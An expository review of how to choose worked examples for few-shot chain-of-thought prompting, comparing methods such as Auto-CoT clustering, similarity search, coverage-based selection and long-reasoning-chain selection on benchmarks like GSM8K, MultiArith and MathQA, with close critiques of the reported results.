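# Choosing worked examples for few-shot reasoning prompts by difficulty and correctness

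## Exemplars, reasoning chains and the choices to be made

A large language model continues text, so when a few solved problems come before an unsolved one, the model will usually work through the new problem in the same style. This is called few-shot prompting, and each solved problem is an exemplar. The choice of exemplars can change how often the model gets the answer right, sometimes by a lot.

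An exemplar has three parts: a question, a reasoning chain (the written steps that lead to the answer, or "chain of thought" in much of the literature) and the answer itself. Here is a short one:

> Question: Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. How much money is left?
>
> Reasoning chain: Five bagels at 3 dollars each cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. Olivia started with 23 dollars, and 23 − 15 = 8.
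>
> Answer: 8.

A few-shot prompt contains several exemplars, often eight, followed by the question to be answered. The exemplars affect only the output that follows them and leave the model's parameters unchanged.

The bagel problem is lightly reworded from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that started this line of work. Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand, on subjects such as trees, parked cars and lollipops. Earlier few-shot prompts had given only questions and answers. Adding the reasoning chains raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems.

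The paper also tested whether the reasoning steps caused the improvement. LaMDA 137B, a smaller Google model, scored 6.5% on GSM8K with question-and-answer exemplars and 14.3% with reasoning chains. It scored 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the chain and 6.1% when the chain came after the answer. So the gain seems to depend on the model writing real steps before the answer.

Most later papers reused the same eight exemplars, usually as a baseline. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, since Wei and colleagues did not tune the exemplars and none of the eight problems takes more than two arithmetic operations.

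### Prompts without exemplars

A zero-shot prompt contains no exemplars. It usually consists of the question and an instruction to reason step by step. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used the phrase "Let's think step by step". Its method first has the model produce a reasoning chain, then calls it again with that chain and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get an answer that a program can grade.

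On GSM8K, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 10.4% with the question alone and 40.7% with an added instruction to reason in steps. Two exemplars with reasoning chains gave 41.3%, and eight gave 48.7%. Most of the gain came from getting the model to write out steps, and the eight exemplars added another eight points. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, the instruction gave 78.7%, two exemplars 84.8% and eight 93.0%.

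The evidence conflicts on how many exemplars are enough. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, a survey by Yu, He and colleagues (2023), reports that accuracy rises sharply up to about two exemplars and very little after that. But in the GSM8K results above, almost all of the benefit came from exemplars added after the second.

### One output or many

All of those scores used greedy decoding, in which the model produces a single output by always taking its most probable next word. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced an alternative called self-consistency. The model writes many reasoning chains for one question, with some randomness in word choice, and the most frequent final answer is used.

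In one example, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? With greedy decoding, PaLM 540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The idea is that correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken chains tend to reach different ones.

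Self-consistency with 40 samples per question raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. That is a bigger gain than most ways of choosing exemplars have produced, so scores with self-consistency are not comparable to scores with greedy decoding. The method generates up to 40 times as much text, though Wang and colleagues say 5 or 10 samples bring most of the gain. They also found that accuracy closely tracks the share of samples that agree with the winning answer, so low agreement is a usable sign that a question is hard for the model.

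### How much the writing and the order matter

The most quoted evidence that exemplars need care comes from a toy task in which a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others do not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Three of the paper's co-authors independently wrote reasoning chains for the same questions. With LaMDA 137B, the first person's chains gave 99.6% accuracy, the second's 77.5% and the third's 71.4%. The writing alone made a difference of 28.2 points on a task where guessing gives 50%.

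Coin flipping is an extreme case. On GSM8K the same three people's chains gave 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%, and the person who scored lowest on coin flips scored highest, so none of them wrote the best exemplars for both tasks. Coin flipping is also unusually sensitive to exemplar order. The third person's score had a standard deviation of 11.1 points across five orderings. Wei and colleagues suspect that with only two possible answers, several exemplars in a row with the same answer push the model towards it. They also tried to write a prompt that would make a model reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors failed despite their best attempts, and a third wrote a prompt that solved the task perfectly.

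For word problems the evidence on order is less clear. Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, shuffled the eight hand-written exemplars ten times and saw GSM8K accuracy fall as low as 59.8%, against a reported 63.1%. The 63.1% is the score of one ordering on OpenAI's code-davinci-002, not an average as they describe it, since Wei and colleagues averaged over orderings only for LaMDA. Using the same eight exemplars and model with greedy decoding, Wang and colleagues got 60.1%, and Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, got 61.0% with the step-by-step instruction added. The worst of the ten orderings is therefore 0.3 points below what Wang and colleagues got without looking for a bad one, and the 3.3-point gap probably mixes order with other differences between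 the runs. Whatever the mix, a selection method that beats the hand-written exemplars by two or three points in one ordering has not shown much.

The 2022 paper also tested how the choice of questions in the prompt affects accuracy. The researchers drew three random sets of eight exemplars from GSM8K's training questions, with the solutions that crowd workers had written. On GSM8K, where these exemplars were in-distribution (from the same dataset as the test questions), the three sets scored 12.6%, 12.7% and 12.6% with LaMDA 137B. On MAWPS, another collection of word problems, they scored 53.9%, 60.9% and 54.2%. The choice of set made almost no difference on GSM8K but changed the score by up to seven points on MAWPS.

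### What the chooser has to start from

Exemplars come from a candidate pool, the set of available questions. The information attached to those questions limits how one can choose among them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, assume that only questions are available and have the model write the reasoning chains. Some of these chains will reach an incorrect answer, which makes them wrong exemplars. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, also start with only questions, but have a person write solutions for the few they select, between four and eight depending on the dataset. This takes little human work but more machine work, because the model first answers up to 1,000 questions ten times each.

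A pool may instead hold questions with correct answers but no worked solutions. Shum and colleagues handle this case by having the model write a chain for each question and discarding every chain whose final answer does not match the given answer.

Choosing examples is easiest when the pool has full solutions. The training sets of GSM8K and MathQA have them, so Fu and colleagues could search the reasoning chains there directly. MultiArith has no full solutions, so they picked the eight longest questions and wrote the chains by hand.

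Four selection criteria recur in the literature, and the table gives what each starting situation allows.

| Criterion | Questions only | Questions with answers | Questions with full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over kinds of question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long solutions | Only through a stand-in, such as question length | Only through a stand-in, such as question length | Yes, by counting steps |
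| Questions the model is unsure of | Yes, at the cost of repeated sampling | Yes, at the same cost | Yes, at the same cost |
| Correct answers only | No, unless a person writes or checks the solutions | Yes, by comparison with the known answer | Yes, as far as the dataset's solutions are right |

### Measures of difficulty

Two of these criteria, long solutions and high model uncertainty, favor hard problems but define difficulty differently.

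The most common measure of difficulty is step count, the number of steps in a reasoning chain. Fu and colleagues define a step as a line of text, which makes the count easy to compute but dependent on how the writer laid out the solution. By their count, the eight hand-written exemplars average 3.4 steps, although Wei and colleagues describe the same problems as taking at most two.

Question length is a cruder measure of difficulty, but it requires only the question, so it can be used before anyone has written a solution.

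Uncertainty is how much a model's answers to one question vary when it answers several times. Diao and colleagues compute it in several ways, and the simplest is disagreement. If the model answers *k* times and gives *h* different answers, then

u = h / k.

Ten samples with two distinct answers give u = 0.2. Disagreement ignores how the answers divide, which entropy takes into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

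where pᵢ is the share of samples that gave the *i*-th distinct answer. A five-five split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, and a nine-one split has 0.33, though disagreement is 0.2 in both. The same paper tried the variance of numerical answers, and also tried asking the model how confident it was. The last of these worked badly, because the models were overconfident.

Error rate is the share of wrong answers over a group of questions or over repeated attempts at one question. It is the most direct of the four measures and the only one that requires knowing the correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues ran text-davinci-002 on MultiArith's 600 questions with the step-by-step instruction, it got 128 wrong, an error rate of 21.3%.

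The measures of difficulty can disagree badly, as one of those 128 failures shows. A chef must cook nine potatoes, has already cooked seven, and needs three minutes for each. How long will the rest take? The question is short and takes two operations to solve (9 − 7 = 2, then 2 × 3 = 6 minutes), so by question length or step count it is among the easiest word problems. By error rate, though, it is a hard kind of question. The model tried to total the time for all nine potatoes and got that sum wrong too, answering 21. It made the same misreading on two variants with different numbers, answering 78 minutes instead of 48 and 135 instead of 63.

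Uncertainty could be high or low on a question the model finds hard. Suppose the model misreads "the rest" the same way in all ten samples and does its sums correctly. It then gives only one distinct answer, so disagreement is 0.1, the lowest possible value, even though the answer is always wrong. Anyone choosing exemplars by uncertainty would pass over this question.

### Benchmarks and models

Studies of exemplar choice report accuracy on a fairly small set of benchmarks:

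- GSM8K: grade-school word problems that take several steps, with about 1,300 test questions and written solutions for the training questions.
- MultiArith: 600 simpler arithmetic word problems, with answers but no reasoning chains.
- MathQA: mathematical word problems with written solutions, which are much noisier than GSM8K's.
- MATH: high-school competition problems with full solutions, considerably harder than GSM8K.
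- ProverQA: logic problems in English, in which the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises.
- AIME 2025: the 30 problems of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each with a whole-number answer.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

The early experiments relied mainly on two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and code-davinci-002 (also known as Codex), a related model trained on computer code. code-davinci-002 was usually better at word problems. With the eight hand-written exemplars, Wei and colleagues measured 63.1% on GSM8K for code-davinci-002 and 46.9% for text-davinci-002. OpenAI has since retired both models, so the 2022 results are hard to rerun. They may not carry over to newer models either. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025)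 found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series gain little or nothing from exemplars on GSM8K and MATH.

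## Spreading exemplars over kinds of question by clustering

A simple way to choose exemplars is to search the candidate pool for the questions most similar to the one to be answered. When the model writes the exemplars' solutions itself, this method can do worse than choosing at random.

Zhang and colleagues tested choosing exemplars similar to the test question on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. They used Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test question, they took the eight questions with the closest embeddings, had text-davinci-002 write a reasoning chain for each, and put all eight in the prompt. Accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 86.2% for eight random questions with model-written chains and 91.7% for the hand-written exemplars.

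The researchers call the problem "misleading by similarity". Of the 128 questions the model had got wrong without exemplars, it still got 46.9% wrong with similar exemplars, compared with 25.8% with random ones. A model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, so the similar exemplars chosen for a hard question are likely to contain the mistake the model would make on it.

For example, one of the three problems about a chef cooking potatoes has a correct answer of 63 minutes. When it was the test question, similarity search chose the other two as exemplars, and both of their reasoning chains contained the same misreading of "the rest". The model repeated the error and answered 135, whereas it answered 63 when given random exemplars.

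The random exemplars contained mistakes too. In one, adults pay 5 dollars for a meal and kids eat free, and the model added the eight kids to the 35-dollar bill to get 43. In another, it calculated (79 − 44) / 5 as 15, which the paper marks as correct although the answer is 7. But neither mistake involved misreading "the rest", and the model did not copy them.

### Similar exemplars with reliable solutions

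Similarity search did better when people had written the solutions. On GSM8K it scored 48.0%, against 47.6% for random exemplars and 46.9% for the eight hand-written exemplars. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it scored 39.7%, against 36.2% and 35.8%. These gains are small. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so the lead over random exemplars there is about nine questions.

Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, found a larger effect on GSM8K with code-davinci-002. Accuracy was 60.6% with random exemplars, 64% with exemplars whose embeddings were closest to the test question's, and 68.1% with exemplars chosen by a finer comparison that matches questions word by word.

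In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) held the dataset fixed and told GPT-3.5 to make up a few problems, solve them, and then answer the test question. It scored 71.5% on GSM8K and 33.3% on MATH with problems relevant to the test question, and 75.1% and 36.3% with random math problems. Even with biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works, it scored 75.3% on GSM8K.

The researchers then checked 50 made-up MATH problems of each kind by hand. The model had solved 86% of the random ones correctly but only 62% of the relevant ones, probably because a problem that resembles a competition question is itself hard. Next they put the made-up problems into an ordinary few-shot prompt and replaced the model's answers with GPT-4's, which were mostly right. On MATH, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 44.4% with relevant exemplars and from 39.2% to 40.0% with random ones. On GSM8K, accuracy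 was about the same with both kinds. So similar exemplars are a reasonable choice if their solutions are reliable, but they are risky if the model wrote the solutions and nobody checked them.

### The Auto-CoT procedure

Auto-CoT is the method Zhang and colleagues built for the case where nobody can check. It makes one prompt for a whole dataset, with one exemplar from each of several groups of similar questions:

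1. Compute an embedding for every question with Sentence-BERT.
2. Sort the questions into *k* clusters with k-means. This algorithm places *k* centres, assigns each question to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its questions, and repeats until the clusters settle. Here *k* is the number of exemplars wanted, usually eight.
3. In each cluster, take the question nearest the centre and have the model write a chain for it, using "Let's think step by step".
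4. Accept the exemplar only if the question has at most 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the chain has at most five steps, counted as lines. On most of the arithmetic datasets, the final answer must also appear in the chain. If the exemplar fails, try the next nearest question.
5. Put the accepted exemplars before every test question.

The method takes its questions from the test set, so the exemplars are always in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for questions that arrive in batches of 30. The model answers the first batch without exemplars, and each later batch uses exemplars drawn from the earlier ones. From the second batch on, this version did about as well as the hand-written exemplars.

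The length rule in step 4 is meant to remove mistakes, since the model makes them more often on long questions and in long chains, but in practice it selects easy problems. Sixty tokens is roughly 45 words, and the average GSM8K question has 47, so the rule probably excludes about half of that dataset. It also excludes any problem whose chain runs to seven lines.

It also misses short mistakes. In one of the GSM8K exemplars that Auto-CoT accepted, a shopkeeper counts 100 customers on the first day, 50 more than that on the second, and 500 in total over the three days. The model answered that 500 came on the third day, but the correct number is 250.

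### Results on ten datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared Auto-CoT with the step-by-step instruction alone and with the hand-written exemplars, all on text-davinci-002. They averaged the Auto-CoT scores over three runs.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Instruction only | Hand-written exemplars | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic | 78.7 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 40.7 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
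| AddSub | Arithmetic | 74.7 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| AQuA | Arithmetic | 33.5 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| SingleEq | Arithmetic | 78.7 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 63.7 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| CSQA | Common sense | 64.6 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| StrategyQA | Common sense | 54.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Last letters | Symbols | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Coin flip | Symbols | 91.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

Auto-CoT matches or beats the hand-written exemplars on all ten datasets, though its lead is a point or less on eight of them. It therefore saves the work of writing exemplars without losing accuracy. The results are weaker evidence that spreading exemplars over clusters itself helps. A single set of hand-written exemplars served five of the six arithmetic datasets, while Auto-CoT made a new set from each dataset's own questions. Random GSM8K exemplars with human-written solutions also scored 47.6%, close to Auto-CoT's 47.9%.

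The results with code-davinci-002 are more mixed. Auto-CoT beat the hand-written exemplars on GSM8K (62.8% to 59.4%) and AddSub (91.9% to 84.6%) but lost on MultiArith (93.2% to 96.8%). The GSM8K lead depends on the baseline, because Wei and colleagues reported 63.1% for the same hand-written exemplars on the same model, slightly above Auto-CoT's score.

### How many of the eight exemplars are right

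The case for taking one exemplar per cluster is that a model's mistakes tend to be concentrated in certain clusters. Zhang and colleagues sorted MultiArith into eight clusters and found that the model got 52.3% of the questions wrong in one of them, compared with 21.3% overall. They found the same pattern on other datasets and with other numbers of clusters.

They then suppose that all the mistakes fall in that one cluster, and mistakenly say that one question per cluster gives a "higher than 7/8 = 87.5% chance" that all eight exemplars are correct. Under their assumption, seven exemplars are certain to be right and the eighth is right with probability 1 − 0.523 = 0.477, so the chance that all eight are right is about 48%. The expected share of right exemplars is above 87.5%, because seven out of eight are right even in the worst case. It is (7 + 0.477) / 8, or about 93%.

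Still, 48% compares well with random selection. With an error rate of 21.3%, eight random exemplars have a 0.787⁸, or about 15%, chance of all being correct, and on average 79% of them are correct.

But this depends mostly on the assumption that one cluster holds all the mistakes. A cluster with a 52.3% error rate could hold all 128 only if it had about 245 questions, or 41% of the dataset. Random selection would then take about three exemplars from it, and Auto-CoT only one. If the clusters instead have 75 questions each, the high-error cluster holds about 39 mistakes and the other 89 lie elsewhere. If those 89 are spread evenly, the chance that all eight exemplars are correct is 0.477 × 0.83⁷, or about 13%, and the expected share of correct exemplars is again 79%, neither of which is better than random selection.

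Selecting one exemplar per cluster guarantees that at most one comes from the bad cluster. When the test question is in that cluster, similarity search can take all eight exemplars from it, and about four of them would then be wrong, probably in similar ways. Random selection already has most of this advantage over similarity search.

The number of wrong exemplars in Auto-CoT's prompts suggests that the length rule matters at least as much as the clustering. On MultiArith, random selection should give 1.7 wrong exemplars out of eight. Clustering without the length rule gave 1.3, and adding the rule cut it to 0.3. On GSM8K the figures are 4.7, 3 and 1.7, so the two steps helped about equally. On AddSub, clustering alone gave 5 wrong exemplars where random selection should give about 2, and the length rule cut that to 1.7. These are averages over only three runs, so the exact numbers don't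 mean much. Zhang and colleagues also found that one or two wrong exemplars out of eight did little harm on MultiArith.

Choosing the question nearest each cluster's centre also helped. In a separate MultiArith test that used only exemplars with correct answers, the nearest questions gave 93.7%, random questions from each cluster 89.2%, and the farthest ones 88.7%. Typical questions therefore scored 4.5 points higher than random ones, even though both sets were spread equally over the clusters. Random selection from the whole dataset, without removing wrong answers, gave 86.2%. On this dataset, much of Auto-CoT's gain seems to come from choosing short, typical questions rather than from diversity.

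### Covering what a question needs

Later methods look for exemplars that together contain everything needed to answer a particular test question, a property usually called coverage. Unlike Auto-CoT, these methods make a new prompt for each test question and generally assume that the answers in the pool are correct.

Choosing exemplars for coverage works best when the answer has distinct parts, as in semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal command. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, were early to point out that scoring each exemplar separately often leaves parts uncovered. Gupta and colleagues give the example "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". Similarity search returns several near-copies about meeting Jim tomorrow, and none shows how to look up somebody's manager. A better set would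 include a less similar request about Doug and his boss.

Their method scores a set of exemplars *Z* against a question by

cover(Z) = Σₛ max c(s, z),

where *s* runs over the words of the question, c(s, z) is how closely exemplar *z* matches word *s* in context, and the maximum is over the exemplars in *Z*. A word counts as covered if one exemplar matches it well, and a second match adds nothing. The algorithm adds exemplars one at a time, each time taking the one that raises the total most.

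On semantic parsing with code-davinci-002, this method averaged 70.3% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for choosing the exemplars with the closest embeddings and 61.2% for word matching that scores each exemplar alone. On a test of new combinations of familiar parts, it reached 61.2%, compared with 11.9% for choosing by closest embeddings.

On GSM8K, choosing the exemplars as a set did not improve accuracy, which was 67.4%, against 68.1% for the same word matching without set selection. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because the exemplars are in-distribution, so a single good match often shows most of what the question needs. They also note that the method can choose less relevant exemplars to cover a stray word, and that it uses only what the question states explicitly. The second limit seems serious for math, where the difficulty is often in a step that the question never mentions.

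Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, also found large effects in parsing and tiny ones in math. On GeoQuery, where the task is to turn questions about geography into database queries, Llama-3.1-8B with four exemplars scored 12.5% with random exemplars, 62.8% with the most similar ones, 33.8% with the most similar ones within a small diverse pool, and 71.1% with a mixed rule that rewards both similarity to the question and difference from the exemplars already chosen.

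Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps on harder tasks, including math, but their GSM8K results barely support this. Across three models, each tested with four and eight exemplars, the best and worst methods never differed by more than 1.2 points, and random selection came first in two of the six comparisons. Their finding that diversity helps when the exemplars come from another dataset may be more useful. For judging movie reviews, similar exemplars did best when they were also movie reviews, but the mixed rule did better when the exemplars were Amazon product reviews.

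Two recent methods define coverage by topic or cluster instead of by word. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict which topics a question needs and which topics each exemplar covers. The method gives more weight to topics the model does badly on without exemplars, and less to topics that earlier exemplars already cover. The paper tests it on six question-answering and inference datasets, none of them math. On medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.2% with random exemplars, 67.9% with similar ones, 68.9% with Gupta and colleagues' set method and 70.2% with topic coverage. Most of the gain over random exemplars comes from similarity, and coverage adds a point or two.

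Xin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UCS*, cluster the pool using embeddings from the model they are prompting. They then add a bonus to existing selection methods for sets that reach many clusters. The bonus also counts clusters not yet seen, whose number they estimate with a statistical method for working out how many species a survey has missed. In tests on classifying what a user wants, the largest gain was 6.2 points, when the bonus was added to a method that uses the same exemplars for every question.

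Xin and colleagues also report gains in eight of nine tests on reasoning tasks, but each test used only 40 questions. The biggest gain, from 13.3% to 25.8%, amounts to five questions. They leave mathematical reasoning to future work. On one classification dataset, their bonus moved the choice entirely to questions that were alone in their clusters, the opposite of the typical questions that did best in Auto-CoT. Nobody seems to have tested which kind of question works better for word problems with correct solutions.

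### Matching skills

Questions can also be grouped by the skill needed to solve them. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 name the skill behind each training question and then merge similar names, which cut about 5,000 skills to 117 for MATH and about 500 to 22 for GSM8K. For each test question, the model picks one skill from the list, and the prompt includes randomly chosen exemplars with that label, along with their human-written solutions.

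GPT-4 scored 53.9% on MATH with this method, against 50.3% with exemplars from the same broad topic, such as algebra or geometry. MATH has 5,000 test questions, so the gain is about 180 questions and unlikely to be due to chance. On GSM8K, where GPT-4 had little room to improve, it scored 94.3%, against 92.9% with random exemplars. The method uses the labels to find similar exemplars, so it is still similarity search, with a better measure of similarity.

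Small models don't get the same overall benefit. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptMI*, tested skill matching on five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found about the same accuracy on MATH as with fixed or random exemplars. Qwen2.5-1.5B did better with skill-matched exemplars than with random ones on questions it found difficult (31.2% against 21.9%), but worse on easy questions (71.8% against 80.1%).

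The comparison with random exemplars is more reliable here than the one with fixed exemplars, because He and colleagues sorted the questions by how well the model had answered with the fixed exemplars. That sorting makes the fixed set look bad on the difficult questions and good on the easy ones. Based on the cases they examined, they think extra material in the exemplars leads a small model to overcomplicate questions it could already solve. In one case, exemplars full of equations led the model to set up a system of equations when trying a few small numbers would have been enough.

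*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) describes a set of new, deliberately hard problems labeled by skill. Using up to four of these problems as exemplars for MATH questions that need the same skill beat both of the paper's baselines. But the exemplars were well matched as well as hard, so we can't tell which property helped.

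## Choosing problems with long reasoning chains

A simpler way to get hard exemplars needs neither skill labels nor a second model. You sort the solved problems by the length of their solutions and take the longest. Fu and colleagues proposed this under the name complexity-based prompting. The procedure depends on what the candidate pool contains:

1. If the pool has full solutions, count the steps in each one.
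2. Take the eight problems with the most steps and put them, with their solutions, before every test question.
3. If the pool has no solutions, take the eight longest questions instead and write a reasoning chain for each by hand.

On GSM8K, choosing problems with long reasoning chains gives eight exemplars of nine steps each, compared with an average of 3.4 steps for the hand-written exemplars and 2.8 for eight random training problems. Every test question gets the same prompt, so there is no need to search for exemplars at test time.

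The hypothesis is that hard problems contain the skills of easy ones. A nine-step problem about a shop probably includes the multiplication and subtraction that a two-step problem needs, and also requires carrying intermediate results forward. A model that has seen only hard problems should then cope with easy ones too, though one that has seen only easy problems may not cope with hard ones. Fu and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and their breakdown by question difficulty gives it mixed support. The main evidence for the method is its overall accuracy.

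### How much of the gain comes from long chains

The main result is that long-chain exemplars beat the hand-written ones by an average of 5.3 points with text-davinci-002 and 6.2 with code-davinci-002, with a largest gain of 18. But the hand-written exemplars have short chains and also come from none of the test datasets. Adding a comparison with random problems from each dataset's training set separates these two effects, because those problems are in-distribution but their chains are not especially long. The table uses greedy decoding throughout. The fifth column is random minus hand-written, and the last is long-chain minus random.

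| Model and dataset | Hand-written | Random | Long-chain | Gain from the dataset's own problems | Gain from long chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 48.1 | 49.7 | 55.4 | +1.6 | +5.7 |
| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | 90.8 | 89.5 | 94.2 | −1.3 | +4.7 |
| text-davinci-002, MathQA | 30.1 | 34.8 | 36.0 | +4.7 | +1.2 |
| code-davinci-002, GSM8K | 61.0 | 60.4 | 66.6 | −0.6 | +6.2 |
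| code-davinci-002, MultiArith | 95.8 | 97.3 | 95.8 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| code-davinci-002, MathQA | 29.3 | 40.5 | 47.3 | +11.2 | +6.8 |

Choosing problems with long reasoning chains adds just under four points of accuracy on average. On MathQA, the gain with code-davinci-002 was 18 points, but 11.2 of those came from using MathQA's own problems as exemplars, which almost any selection method would do, and 6.8 came from picking the ones with long chains. The 6.8-point gain depends on greedy decoding. With self-consistency, random exemplars scored 58.2% and those with long chains scored 58.6%.

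On MultiArith with code-davinci-002, random exemplars scored 97.3% and long-chain exemplars scored 95.8%. The gap is nine questions out of 600 on a dataset the model had nearly solved, so I wouldn't read it as evidence that the long-chain exemplars hurt, but they certainly didn't help. The result is also little evidence about step count, since the long-chain exemplars there were really the longest questions.

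The method clearly works on GSM8K. On about 1,300 questions, exemplars with long reasoning chains beat random ones by 5.7 and 6.2 points with greedy decoding, and by 9.5 and 5.3 points with self-consistency.

The evidence is weaker outside math. On three datasets without written solutions, StrategyQA, Date Understanding (working out dates) and Penguins (comparing penguins by attributes such as age), Fu and colleagues chose exemplars by question length. On StrategyQA, text-davinci-002 rose from 66.9% with the hand-written exemplars to 77.0%. The other five comparisons ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.8. They list one of these, Date Understanding with code-davinci-002, as a 3.6-point gain over the hand-written exemplars, but that is the gain over exemplars made from simple questions. The gain over the hand-written ones is 0.8 points, or two questions out of 250.

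### Steps, text length and layout

Choosing problems with more steps also increases the total number of steps and the amount of text in the prompt, and either might explain the gain. Fu and colleagues checked this on validation sets of 200 questions, where one question changes accuracy by half a percentage point.

| Exemplars in the prompt | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| Eight problems with the most steps | 58.5 | 42.5 |
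| More problems with fewer steps, same total number of steps | 51 | 37.5 |
| Eight problems with the most text | 57 | 31 |
| Eight problems with as many steps, but shorter ones | 51 | 30.5 |
| Eight random problems | 52.5 | 33 |

The total number of steps doesn't explain the gain. On GSM8K, a prompt with 24 three-step problems has the same 72 steps as one with eight nine-step problems, but it scored 7.5 points lower. It also did no better than a prompt with eight random problems, despite having three times as many exemplars.

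Prompt length doesn't explain the advantage of more reasoning steps on MathQA either. The longest prompt had 7,600 characters, against 4,900 for the prompt with the most steps, but scored 11.5 points lower. The same comparison is a much weaker test on GSM8K, because the longest prompt's examples also averaged more than seven steps each. That prompt had 12,600 characters, against 8,400 for the prompt with the most steps, and their scores differed by three questions.

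The fourth row matters most in practice. Both GSM8K prompts in that comparison had eight exemplars and 72 steps, but the steps averaged 74 characters in one and 36 in the other, which is hardly more than an equation with its units. The exemplars with short steps scored 51%, slightly below random ones, and the same thing happened on MathQA. Fu and colleagues conclude that step count is the most prominent factor "given moderate per-step length", and these results show that the condition matters. Anyone ranking a pool by line count should check that the top-ranked examples aren't just ordinary solutions split into many short lines.

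Layout also affects accuracy, as Fu and colleagues found when they replaced the line breaks between steps with periods, semicolons or labels such as "step 1". Long-chain exemplars beat short-chain ones under every format, by 10 to 15.5 points on GSM8K and by 2.5 to 8.5 on MathQA. But switching from line breaks to labels lowered the long-chain prompt's accuracy by 6.5 points on each dataset. On GSM8K, that drop is about as large as the gain from using long chains instead of random exemplars.

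Comparing long-chain exemplars with short-chain ones also makes the long chains look more helpful than comparing them with random ones. On GSM8K, short-chain exemplars scored 43.0%, random ones 52.5% and long-chain ones 58.5%. More than half of the 15.5-point gap between short and long chains comes from the poor performance of very short chains, which random selection would mostly avoid.

### Typical questions and similar questions

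Fu and colleagues also compared their method with similarity search and centroid selection on the same validation sets. Centroid selection takes the eight questions whose embeddings lie closest to all the others, meaning the most typical questions in the dataset.

| Method | GSM8K | MultiArith | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 86.5 | 33.0 |
| Centroid | 52.0 | 92.0 | 32.0 |
| Similarity search | 56.0 | 88.0 | 69.5 |
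| Long chains | 58.5 | 93.0 | 42.5 |

On MultiArith, typical questions did nearly as well as long ones, consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found, but on the two harder datasets they did no better than random ones. Similarity search did best on MathQA, by 27 points. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the many validation questions that match a training question except for the numbers, so that the exemplar already contains the right calculation. The advantage would disappear on questions with no such match in the training set.

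They also argue that similarity search needs solutions for the whole training set, more than 10,000 problems, while their method needs only eight. This is true only when they choose problems by question length. Ranking problems by step count requires a solution to every problem in the pool, so the 58.5% result on GSM8K used as many written solutions as similarity search did.

### Question length as a stand-in

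With only eight written solutions, using the longest GSM8K questions as exemplars gave 52.5% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for medium-length ones and 49.0% for the shortest. Fu and colleagues present these figures as a sign that the method works under any measure of difficulty. Accuracy does rise with question length, but the gap between the longest and shortest is only seven validation questions, and random exemplars also scored 52.5% on the same set.

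MathQA problems can also be ranked by the length of the formula that solves them. Using the problems with the longest formulas as examples gave 43.5% accuracy, slightly better than choosing by step count, but medium-length formulas (33.5%) did worse than the shortest (37.5%). This ranking requires a formula for each problem, so it doesn't help with a pool of questions that lack them.

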